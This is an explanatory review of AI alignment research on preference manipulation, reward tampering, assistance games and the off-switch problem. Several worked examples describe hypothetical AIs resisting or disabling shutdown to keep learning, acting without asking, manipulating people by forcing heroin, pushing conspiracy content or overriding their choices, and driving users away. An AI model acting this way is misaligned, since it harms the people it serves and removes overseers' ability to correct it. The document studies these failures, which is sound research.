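The difference in average reward has to be more than zero. In a contrived example from the paper's appendix, changing the person earns a reward of 1 at every step, while leaving them alone earns a tiny reward at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Both average 1 in the long run, so the best policy never settles: it is influence at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one, however long the horizon.

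A "sufficiently long" horizon can be very long. If changing the diner loses the assistant 2 points and then gains it 0.001 points per dinner, it recovers the loss after 2,000 dinners, or about five and a half years. The theorem guarantees an incentive over longer horizons, but an assistant with a one-year horizon would have none.

The theorem assumes that distant rewards count at full value, so its guarantee may not hold if the AI discounts them. An AI that interacts with Bob indefinitely would show him conspiracy theories only if its discount factor were above 0.55. For a change that sacrificed more reward at first and gained less later, the threshold would be much closer to 1.

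The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he stops believing as soon as the AI leaves him alone. Influencing him still increases the AI's reward, because the content that keeps him a believer also earns 100 points per step. When maintaining a belief earns nothing, as with a nightly reminder of how bad sugar is, it lowers the average reward and could cancel the advantage of influence.

The theorem also concerns a single person with two possible sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could instead represent a society's combined preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations, examining how alignment strength interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the network connecting them. If people pass their new tastes on to friends, an AI that serves all of them could gain more from changing one person than you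 would predict from a model of that person alone.

### Where capability comes in

The theorem has no term for capability. It takes the AI's possible actions and their effects as given and compares the best policies that use them, so it doesn't compare a weak AI with a strong one.

Its proof does bear on the premise that influence gets easier as AI improves. The one-off effort of changing people drops out of the long-run average, so an easy change and a hard one meet the condition equally well. Reducing that effort shortens the horizon at which influence starts to yield more reward, but it can't create an incentive where serving people as they are gives the higher long-run average. At very long horizons, then, the ease of influence matters less than whether an AI can ever serve people as they are as well as it could serve them once changed.

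Greater capability could still affect both the horizon and the averages. Suppose developers reward an assistant for a diner's satisfaction over a year, but the assistant can predict the effects of its actions only a week ahead. It will miss any plan whose benefits take a month to appear, so its effective horizon is about a week. As its planning improves, it can discover ways of influencing the diner that would always have increased its reward.

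A more capable AI also has more actions. If none of its actions can affect θ, the person's preferences develop naturally under every policy, and no objective can create an influence incentive. An assistant that learns to write a convincing essay against sugar gains an action that could meet the theorem's condition, perhaps for the first time. But as in the cost model, better baking also raises the average from serving her, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that average rises faster than the average from changing her.

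*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal result that does depend on capability. In its model, designers have preferences too complex to write down, so the AI maximises an approximation. The model represents an AI with no competence as a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world, and a very capable AI as the policy that is best for the approximation given full knowledge of the world. The paper gives conditions under which the first policy is useless but safe and the second leads to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

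That result comes closer to the claim that greater capability makes an objective more dangerous, but the preferences in it never change, and the danger comes from errors in the approximation. A theorem supporting a similar conclusion about influence would have to describe how quickly an AI gets better at both giving people what they want and persuading them to want something else as its capability grows.

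### Three effects of a longer horizon

Before 2024, researchers gave conflicting advice about how far ahead AI systems should optimize. Some recommended short horizons to prevent systems from influencing people, while others found that even systems looking only one step ahead could have an incentive to influence them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warned in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that training over long horizons gives recommenders a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. A 2019 talk about YouTube, however, suggested that a longer horizon could remove some forms of influence. The 2024 paper reconciles these views by separating three effects.

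A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a complex idea takes 20 steps, an AI that trains on episodes of 10 steps can never finish the lesson, so it never learns whether finishing would increase its reward. Shortening the horizon prevents slow kinds of influence but not quick ones.

It can also make influence more worthwhile, as with Bob. The AI can influence him on the first step, but it needs two more steps to recover what it loses by upsetting him.

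Finally, planning over a longer horizon can reveal that influencing people lowers later reward, which a short-sighted system misses. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with everything the site recommends. Suppose, with invented figures, that news earns a reward of 5, clickbait earns 8, and every item after clickbait earns only 1. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead picks news, because starting with news earns at least 10 in total, while starting with clickbait earns at most 9.

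It could do better still by showing news and then clickbait, which earns 13. If the interaction has a fixed final step, the AI should show clickbait then, because it has no future trust to lose. A system that looks two steps ahead and replans after every item never reaches a final step, so it keeps showing news. The same horizon can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on whether the interaction ends there or the system only stops looking ahead there.

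All three effects can apply to the same influence. In one of the paper's worked examples, an AI commits at the start either to influencing a person or to leaving them alone. Leaving them alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, 9 on the third, and one point less on each later step, like a craze that gradually wears off. With a horizon of one step, the AI can't bring about the change. With 2 to 5 steps it can, but it would earn less in total than by leaving the person alone. Influence earns more with 6 to 15 steps, and leaving the person alone earns more again from 16 steps onward. Either lengthening or shortening the horizon can therefore make influence the better choice, depending on the original horizon.

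The horizon, or how far ahead a system counts rewards, is an awkward safety control. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly in the hope of reducing clickbait, and its tests succeeded. But they warn that the same change could let a recommender learn to make people addicted, which may keep earning it reward for as long as the user stays. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether real recommenders had learned such strategies.

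A system's horizon can be hard to determine. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video without planning ahead, but its objective was to maximise watch time over the whole session. A video can raise that total by making the user want the next one. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it learns the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session. They suggest treating its horizon as the longest period covered by anything it maximises. Real systems also filter and reorder their recommendations, and viewers' habits change for other reasons, so the match is only approximate.

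*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes another way a long horizon can return. If some kinds of users are easier to predict than others, a recommender that scores well for accurate predictions has an incentive to drive the unpredictable ones away. An algorithm that ignores its effect on the future audience won't act on this incentive. But engineers may run an outer training process that compares several versions of the recommender and keeps the most successful. That process can favour versions that drive users away, even though each version optimises only one step ahead.

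A user who plans far enough ahead may be able to steer the algorithm instead of being changed by it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone whose engagement with a platform doesn't match what she truly values. She can pass up things she would enjoy now so that the algorithm learns what she wants in the long run. Each type of user has a critical horizon, and this sacrifice is worthwhile only if she plans further ahead than that. Otherwise, the algorithm aligns her with its own objective, even though she chooses her strategy first in the model.

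## Does treating preferences as fixed remove the incentive?

The robot in an assistance game treats a diner's taste for cake as fixed, like her date of birth, so it sees nothing to gain by trying to change it. But her taste can still change. If she starts asking for toast, the robot has to explain this while still assuming that her taste is fixed.

### What a causal diagram rules out

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make the most careful case that a fixed θ removes the incentive, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They draw an AI's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects between the AI's actions, the states of the world and the rewards. An AI has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can cause that thing and the thing raises its reward, so the thing must lie on a path of arrows from one of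 the AI's actions to one of its rewards. If no such path exists, even an extremely capable AI has no reason to interfere with it.

The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can walk over to the user, who will correct the reward function, or it can step on tiles that flip the value of each object. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

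A "direct learning" agent, such as the robot in an assistance game, behaves differently because its reward depends on the user's real preferences, θ. It can't see θ, and it treats the user's corrections as data about θ. In the model, its actions can't affect θ, so changing θ can't be one of its goals. Its actions do affect the data, but the data affect its reward only by changing what it does next. Everitt and colleagues conclude that its only possible reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about θ. In the grid, it goes straight to the user if it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy.

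The conclusion depends on three assumptions: the data don't affect the world directly, they carry no information about how the world works, and the reward doesn't depend on them. The third would fail if the diner enjoyed giving her opinion, because the assistant would then have a reason to keep asking for it. Even when all three hold, an incentive to seek informative data can still do harm, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

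Stuart Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar but less formal answer. In an assistance game, the robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward, and the human's choices are only evidence of what that reward is. For example, a diner's smile is evidence that the diner liked the cake, so an assistant whose payoff depends on the diner liking the cake gains nothing by producing the smile some other way.

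*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* questions whether an AI can learn to make this distinction. Suppose people send an agent a large reward to signal that something about the world has satisfied them, and the agent has to work out what it was. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and no observation can refute that. An assistance game avoids this problem only because its designers build in the distinction by specifying how θ produces behaviour, which lets the robot infer θ from the behaviour. If they specify that link wrongly, the robot can pursue the wrong goal even while following its instructions perfectly.

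### Can a learner mislead itself?

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the link was the weak point. The assistance game specifies little about the human except that they know the reward function. Armstrong expected a robot with such a loose model of people to push them into confirming whichever goal was easiest to achieve.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that would do this. Suppose an AI wrongly assumes that people always mean what they say, and could easily make someone say that they like death. It still wouldn't manipulate anyone, because it either recognises that its own action produced the words and doesn't treat them as evidence, or doesn't recognise this and has no reason to take the action.

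Another commenter, jessicata, gave the example of an AI that thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't, and going without is worth 0. After the AI has acted, the person will state their preference and be right 80% of the time. Giving heroin is worth −1 on average, so the AI doesn't give it. If it did, and the person then claimed to like it, the AI would raise its estimate from 40% to about 73% and keep giving it. But before acting, the AI puts the chance of hearing that answer at only 44%, which is too low to justify giving heroin in the first place.

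The AI in this example behaves well partly because it is bad at predicting people. Someone who has just become addicted will almost certainly ask for more, and a capable AI would predict that. jessicata therefore considered an AI with two separate models, one for predicting what people will do and another for interpreting what they do. If the first model assigns a 100% chance to a request for heroin and the second still treats the request as 80% reliable, giving heroin scores about 2.3, so the AI gives it. Both commenters found this design peculiar, and jessicata knew of nobody who had proposed it. Armstrong answered that he had in mind a different design, in which the AI's predictions and interpretations are consistent with each other.

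### The heroin model

He set it out in a follow-up post, *Heroin model*. An AI can either force heroin on a human or leave the human alone. The human then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but they show what the human prefers. A human who receives heroin will desperately seek more, and one who doesn't will moderately avoid it.

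The AI considers five simple preferences, one for each response. It also considers compound preferences, which depend on what the AI does. With five possibilities for each of its two actions there are 25 combinations, of which 20 are new. These are the scores for the preferences that matter here:

| The human's preference | AI forces heroin | AI leaves the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly against heroin | −2 | +2 |
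| Mildly against heroin | −1 | +1 |
| Strongly for heroin | +2 | −2 |
| Strongly for it if forced to take it, mildly against it otherwise | +2 | +1 |

The AI starts with a sensible prior that gives 45% probability to each of the first two rows and 10% to everything else. Even if the human turned out to love heroin in all the remaining cases, forcing heroin on them would score 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. The AI therefore leaves the human alone, which would score at least +1.15.

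Now suppose the AI learns before acting that humans will desperately seek heroin if it is forced on them and moderately avoid it if it isn't. The AI also assumes that humans are rational, meaning that their responses always match their preferences. Only the last row of the table fits both facts. Forcing heroin therefore scores 2 and leaving the human alone scores 1, so the AI forces heroin.

The AI models the human as having always had a preference for "heroin if someone forces it on me". Under that model, forcing heroin on the human doesn't change their preferences; it only selects the outcome in which they are better satisfied. To an onlooker, the AI has turned someone into an addict because addicts are easier to please.

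This is also why Christiano's argument doesn't apply to the AI. The AI knows that its own action causes the craving, but it still counts the craving as evidence because it assumes that any craving reflects a preference the person already had. Similarly, an AI that assumes people are rational could threaten someone with a gun, hear them say they are happy, and conclude that they like being threatened.

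A better assumption would be that forced heroin produces craving whatever the person's preferences are. The craving would then carry no information about those preferences, and the AI would learn only that the person mildly avoids heroin when left alone. With Armstrong's prior, forcing heroin would score at most about −0.45, and leaving the person alone would score 1. But observation can't lead the AI from the first assumption to this one. Any behaviour looks rational under some compound preference, so the AI can predict every action correctly and still misinterpret them all, in which case better prediction makes its conduct worse.

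None of this contradicts the causal-diagram result. The AI forces heroin on someone because it has concluded that they want it, not because it is trying to alter θ or corrupt its data. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn the link between preferences and behaviour from its data, because it never observes preferences, so the designer has to supply the link. They add that a link that assumes a rational user doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. Their result therefore limits an AI's reasons for acting, but the interaction can still change a person's preferences.

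### Minus a thousand

A commenter on *Heroin model* noticed that nothing in the human's behaviour supports the comparison between 2 and 1. If the compound preference scored every outcome 1,000 lower in the branch where the AI forces heroin, the human would behave exactly as before. Once addicted, they would seek heroin just as desperately, because all their options would be worse by the same amount. The AI chooses between the two branches, so the human never does. But forcing heroin would now score −998 instead of 2, so the AI would leave them alone. The AI could learn either version of the preference, depending on its prior.

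Another comment showed why this matters with the example of a hypothetical drug that does nothing except cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Anyone who had taken it once would go to great lengths to get more, but would have been better off never starting.

Armstrong accepted that comparing utility functions always requires some normalisation, a rule for putting them on a common scale, and wondered whether the same rule could apply to the branches of a compound preference. He said he had first thought of the model in terms of reward signals, with the AI treating the frantic search for heroin as a sign that rewards in that branch were high. The commenter asked why the search wouldn't be a sign that life without heroin had become very unpleasant, and Armstrong conceded the point.

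Armstrong and the commenter also disagreed about whether the addict is easier to satisfy. The commenter objected that an addict might be harder to satisfy, because they might want twice as much heroin as the AI can provide. Armstrong replied that heroin was only the first step. The AI could then ask, "Is your true reward function r?", offer more heroin for a yes, and so end up with any r it liked. The commenter predicted that if Armstrong wrote this argument out precisely, it would have the same problem with subtracting 1,000.

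The commenter suggested looking at what people do when they can influence which branch happens. Suppose some event X always happens when the AI forces heroin, and the human can affect X. Someone who prefers the heroin branch will try to make X happen, and someone for whom that branch is 1,000 points worse will try to prevent X. If the human does neither, the AI should score the branches equally, and it then has no incentive to bring about X.

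The objection refutes the model's main prediction, because an AI that treats preferences as fixed won't necessarily force heroin on people. It will do so if its prior favours that branch, much as the stronger AI in the cost model switched between toast and baking when the designers rescaled the points for toast. Armstrong's other claim, that the AI can't tell from behaviour after the event whether it should have left the person alone, still holds.

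The suggested remedy works best against crude interference. People usually try to stop someone coming at them with a syringe, and an AI could learn a lot from that resistance. But a diner whose taste drifts toward toast, one remark at a time, doesn't notice and so doesn't resist. The assistant would score cake and toast equally, which wouldn't protect her, because even a small saving in effort would lead it to favor toast.

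### Manipulation inside an assistance game

Armstrong's later post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* applies the argument to the formal game. In its example, the robot's first move has no effect on the world or the reward. One possible move is manipulation, which could stand for trickery, drugs, propaganda or brain surgery. If the robot chooses it, the human then acts as someone with preference θ′ would; otherwise, the human acts on their real preference, θ. The robot can predict all this but doesn't know θ or θ′.

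The robot could conclude that manipulated people stop pursuing their real preferences. That would be correct, but the robot would have to identify which of its actions were manipulative, and if it could do that, there would have been no problem.

Or the robot could look for a single preference that explains why the person follows θ if left alone and θ′ if manipulated. The standard game generally has no such preference, because its reward depends only on the current state and actions, and so can't depend on the robot's earlier first move. Designers can add one by letting rewards depend on the whole history. The robot then technically doesn't influence any preference, like the AI in the heroin model, but it still chooses between θ and θ′ by which promises the higher score. The result also depends on how the two are scaled, as it did in the heroin model.

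Armstrong considers scaling them so that neither has an advantage. For that, the robot has to distinguish compound preferences from ordinary ones, which it can't do by logic alone. If P is the compound preference and Q is its mirror image (θ′ if the human is left alone, θ if manipulated), then the ordinary preference θ is itself a compound, because it matches P if the robot leaves the human alone and Q if it doesn't. A rule that favours simple preferences might help, but it might also backfire, because "maximises the stimulation of opioid receptors" is a much simpler description than any realistic account of what a person wants.

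He also suggests using the human's first move, which could show whether they would rather keep θ or acquire θ′. Like watching what people do about X, this works only if the human knows that manipulation is possible and can express a view about it.

A reader of the post made a more basic criticism of the game. Both players can see the world state, but the robot isn't supposed to see θ, so the state can't include what is going on inside the human's head. The robot therefore has no reason to manipulate anyone, because the game can't represent manipulation. To represent it, the game would need a second state, hidden from the robot, and a transition rule that lets the robot's actions affect that state. Carroll and colleagues later made a similar change when they let the AI's action determine the next θ.

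Armstrong objects that the game relies on two untrue assumptions: that people know their own θ, and that they act on it rationally, except perhaps for random mistakes of a specific kind. Another comment called these minor failings, since an AI can hardly be expected to work out what people want when they are irrational or can't work it out themselves. Armstrong considers the problem fundamental. In his example, at least, the human knew exactly what they wanted until the robot acted, so their confusion is not to blame.

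### Making people rational

An AI might have a reason to alter people even if it were right about θ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that can either leave someone alone or override them so that they perfectly pursue a reward function the AI chooses. The AI is almost certain of the person's real reward function, but leaves a small probability, ε, that whatever they pursue after the override is what they really want in that situation.

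Suppose, with invented figures, that a person could score 100 by their own reward function but scores only 70, because they forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. The AI can override them so that they pursue the same function perfectly and score 100. This is more than 70 whatever the value of ε, so the AI always gains by overriding someone who isn't fully rational.

The AI might do better with a different function. Suppose ε is 1%, and pursuing some very easy function would score 1,000 by that function and 95 by the person's real one. The AI then expects 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 95, or about 104, which is more than it could get by leaving even a perfectly rational person alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny probability.

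The first override doesn't count as influence in the sense used here, because the person's preferences stay the same. But they lose control of their own conduct, which many people would think at least as bad. The calculation leaves that loss out, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination. If the calculation deducted more than 30 points for the loss, the AI would score higher by leaving the person alone than by overriding them.

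The model also gives the AI no way to help except by overriding. An assistant that could get the person to 100 by reminding them of appointments and cooking their dinner would gain nothing from the first kind of override. It would still have an incentive to use the second kind, which reaches about 104, more than it could reach by serving the person perfectly.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Armstrong illustrates the underlying problem with an agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and from then on presses a second button instead. The switch may have forced the agent to give up the button it liked, freed it to press the one it had wanted all along, or changed which button it enjoys. The agent's complete program is compatible with all three explanations. The same three could explain why a diner starts ordering toast after a month with her assistant.

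The main theorems in Armstrong and Mindermann generalize this, and they are the formal result that Franklin and colleagues cited on the limits of observation. A person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

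For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner, or way of turning preferences into choices, that would produce that policy from that reward function. A diner who always orders cake may love cake and choose well, hate cake and choose as badly as possible, or care about nothing and order by reflex. More data on her choices won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. An AI that picks a policy based only on this knowledge can't rule out a regret, or shortfall from the best possible score, of at least half the maximum.

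Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and show that this preference doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. "She orders by reflex" is barely longer than the policy. Changing "wants R and pursues it well" to "wants the opposite of R and pursues it badly" takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a preference from its reverse.

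The realistic explanation is probably longer than these absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper supports this conjecture with informal arguments. The theorems also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

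One reader of Armstrong's account thought common sense could rule out wrong theories of what people want. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. One such observation seems enough to reject the theory that people want the opposite of what they choose. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd theory is easy to reject, but argued that so many would remain that excluding them all would amount to writing out the correct answer by hand. The reader still expected a few natural assumptions to rule out most of the dangerous theories.

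The reader may well be right about everyday tasks, where the sandwich test's assumption that people mostly choose what they want is a good one. But the same test implies that an addict who reaches for the syringe wants heroin. When an AI has influenced someone, we can't assume that their choices still reflect what they want, because that is the question in dispute.

People can still judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a sensible preference or a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An AI would need similar assumptions built in.

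Looking inside the person's head might also help. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. She calls either way, but if Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even then, the observer would have to trust that a variable labelled as a card estimate was labelled correctly. A brain has no labels, so someone would first have to work out which activity in the diner's brain amounts to wanting toast and which to giving in.

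## When does uncertainty about preferences weaken the incentive?

An assistant that isn't sure whether a diner would like something can ask her, but her answer is useful only while it still reflects her own taste. If the assistant has talked her into agreeing with everything, it learns nothing from her agreement. So an AI that is unsure of people's preferences, θ, and whose objective uses the θ they started with, has some reason to leave those preferences as they are. A small model called the off-switch game shows how strong that reason is.

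### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an AI that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the AI off. Waiting represents deference, because it lets the human decide. The AI tries to maximise the action's value to the human, but only the human knows that value.

Suppose the assistant is thinking of replacing the diner's old oven. It gives a 60% chance that she would be pleased, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that she is attached to the old one, which would make the replacement worth −20. (The figures are invented.) Its options are worth:

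- replace the oven now: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2;
- switch itself off: 0;
- propose the replacement and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will agree if she wants the new oven and switch the assistant off if she doesn't.

Waiting wins by 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the best alternative, and that it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If U is the action's value, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of

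Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

The first quantity is the benefit the AI would give up by switching itself off, which is 6 here. The second is the harm it would risk by going ahead without asking, which is 8.

Waiting helps the assistant only because the diner's answer depends on what she wants. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth −1, and the assistant would do better to switch itself off. If the assistant had already persuaded her to approve whatever it proposed, waiting would be worth −2, the same as not asking. Its best remaining option would be to switch itself off and score 0, so it would lose 6 points by spoiling her judgment. Changing her would make sense only if the benefits to the assistant, such as fewer interruptions, were worth more than those 6 points.

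This protection covers only the judgments that the AI expects to rely on. Being unsure about the oven gives an assistant no reason to avoid changing the diner's politics.

### What happens as the AI learns

Suppose the assistant gets to know the diner better and becomes 99% sure that she wants a new oven. Replacing the old one now is worth 9.7 and asking first is worth 9.9, so asking is still better, but only by 0.2.

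| Chance she wants the new oven | Replace it now | Ask first | Gain over the next best option | Error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The "ask first" column assumes that the diner never makes a mistake. The last column gives the error rate that would cancel the gain from asking, if she is equally likely to answer wrongly whether or not she wants the oven. At 99%, the assistant will stop asking a diner who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. It will also stop asking a diner who is never wrong if the interruption reduces the gain by more than 0.2.

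A more capable AI would presumably reach 99% sooner and on more questions, so this protection fades as the AI gets better at understanding people. But it may not fade everywhere, because such an AI will also consider actions that nobody has had to judge before, and it may be as unsure about those as it once was about the oven.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a similar case, in which an assistant is deciding whether to book someone an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to the traveller, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is always accurate. Booking outright is therefore better if more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong. Answers could be wrong because of a bad phone line, or because travellers lie about what they want or deceive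 themselves.

At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would book the hotel even after hearing a "no". It was so confident beforehand that it would suspect the traveller had misspoken and still put the booking's average value at nearly 3. An answer that can't change the decision is worth nothing to the assistant. It therefore loses its reason to keep the traveller's judgment intact at the same error rate at which it loses its reason to defer.

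Whether an AI defers to fallible people depends on its prior. Neth points out that designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and that writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard. An AI may also avoid evidence about what people want, either because it gives extra weight to worst cases and the evidence could mislead it, or because it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

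Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an AI should always defer. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They also give a formula for the case where the AI's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's approval to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess).

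The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if it were overruled at random. The first term has to outweigh that loss, but the first term shrinks as the AI becomes more certain or as the human's approval becomes less related to U.

An AI's design may also make it act as if it were certain, however little it has learned. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an AI that learns from examples of what someone prefers, such as one amount of butter in a risotto over another. They prove that an AI with no uncertainty never defers to a fallible human, and that if asking carries any penalty, it doesn't defer to an infallible one either. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI saw 30 error-prone comparisons and used one of four learning methods. The AI never deferred when its method kept only a single best estimate of the person's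 tastes. Benavoli and colleagues compare this method to a neural network that gives no measure of its uncertainty.

Designers could make an AI more uncertain about people's preferences than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the AI's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

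### Staying on to learn more

The original game ends after one decision, so an AI that lets someone switch it off gives up only one action. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. ("Corrigible" describes an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.) Suppose the AI proposes the first action and the human tells it to switch off. The AI learns that the first action is bad, but the second might be good and there are 99 rounds left. It therefore stays on, does nothing this round and proposes the second action in the next.

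Letting the human also answer "wait" is a small change that fixes this problem. An instruction to switch off then implies that none of the actions is worth taking, so the AI has no reason to disobey. Human error is harder to deal with, because people are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single action. The AI could submit one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask constantly, like a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. If each question has a downside, the best policy will sometimes be to act without asking.

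The failures in these games are mostly mild. The AI tends to pause or look for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a more worrying version. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant starts baking a cake and sees the diner reach for the off switch. It concludes that she doesn't want cake and is equally likely to want soup or toast. The right dish, perfectly made, is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 50. If the assistant lets her switch it off, she will make the right dish herself, less well, and that is worth 70, so switching off is better than guessing.

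But the assistant could also keep her away from the switch, find out which dish she wants and make it perfectly, an outcome worth close to 100. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same weakness in their own model. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

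Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve wouldn't help. The assistant lets the diner take over because it believes she will make the dish she really wants. If that is true, it can learn what she wants by watching her, and if it isn't, the assistant has no reason to let her take over.

The soup example seems mostly harmless, since the diner gets the dinner she wanted. The harm comes if the AI settles on a wrong answer and stops listening. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that the AI should let them switch it off, because otherwise it will never be sure of the colour. It asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

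The same post includes an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who defends the objection. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its prior had ruled out everything people actually want. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included something 0.1% worse, people would probably still do far better than they could without help. He added that staying on to observe is also an action, which people might object to if, for example, the AI was using scarce resources, so an uncertain AI should ask permission for that too.

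Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to be certain to stop investigating. It will stop when further information isn't worth the effort of getting it, and he expects its best guess at that point to be disastrously wrong under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. In Astral Codex Ten's reading, the two sides disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

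Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doesn't think the loss of deference is bad in itself. Devoted parents wouldn't act on a toddler's wish, made during a tantrum, that they were dead. Shah also expects an AI with the right assumptions to be very reluctant to stop learning too early. If it has billions of years ahead of it, a thousand years is less than a millionth of that time. It would be worth spending those years to learn one more fact about what people want if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

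This defence works only if the AI has the right assumptions about how preferences produce behaviour, and Shah accepts that nobody knows how to specify them. A slight error might be enough to cause a catastrophe, although Shah doubts that an AI could easily overlook the evidence that people don't want to be murdered. The heroin model from the previous section is a reason to worry about less obvious mistakes. Once the AI in that model has finished learning, someone's plea to stop won't change its view of what they want, because it predicted the plea and has already explained it away.

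### When the human knows less than the AI

So far, the human has known whether the proposed action is good, or has at least had a fair chance of judging it. A very capable AI may know a lot that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, assuming that the human is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the AI wants.

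In their main example, someone asks an AI to write code that deletes some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has written is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
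| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the human learns nothing from the question. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the human agrees. The human and the AI then average 1 point. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer the type of code from whether the AI asks, and the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore includes some actions that the human has no chance to stop.

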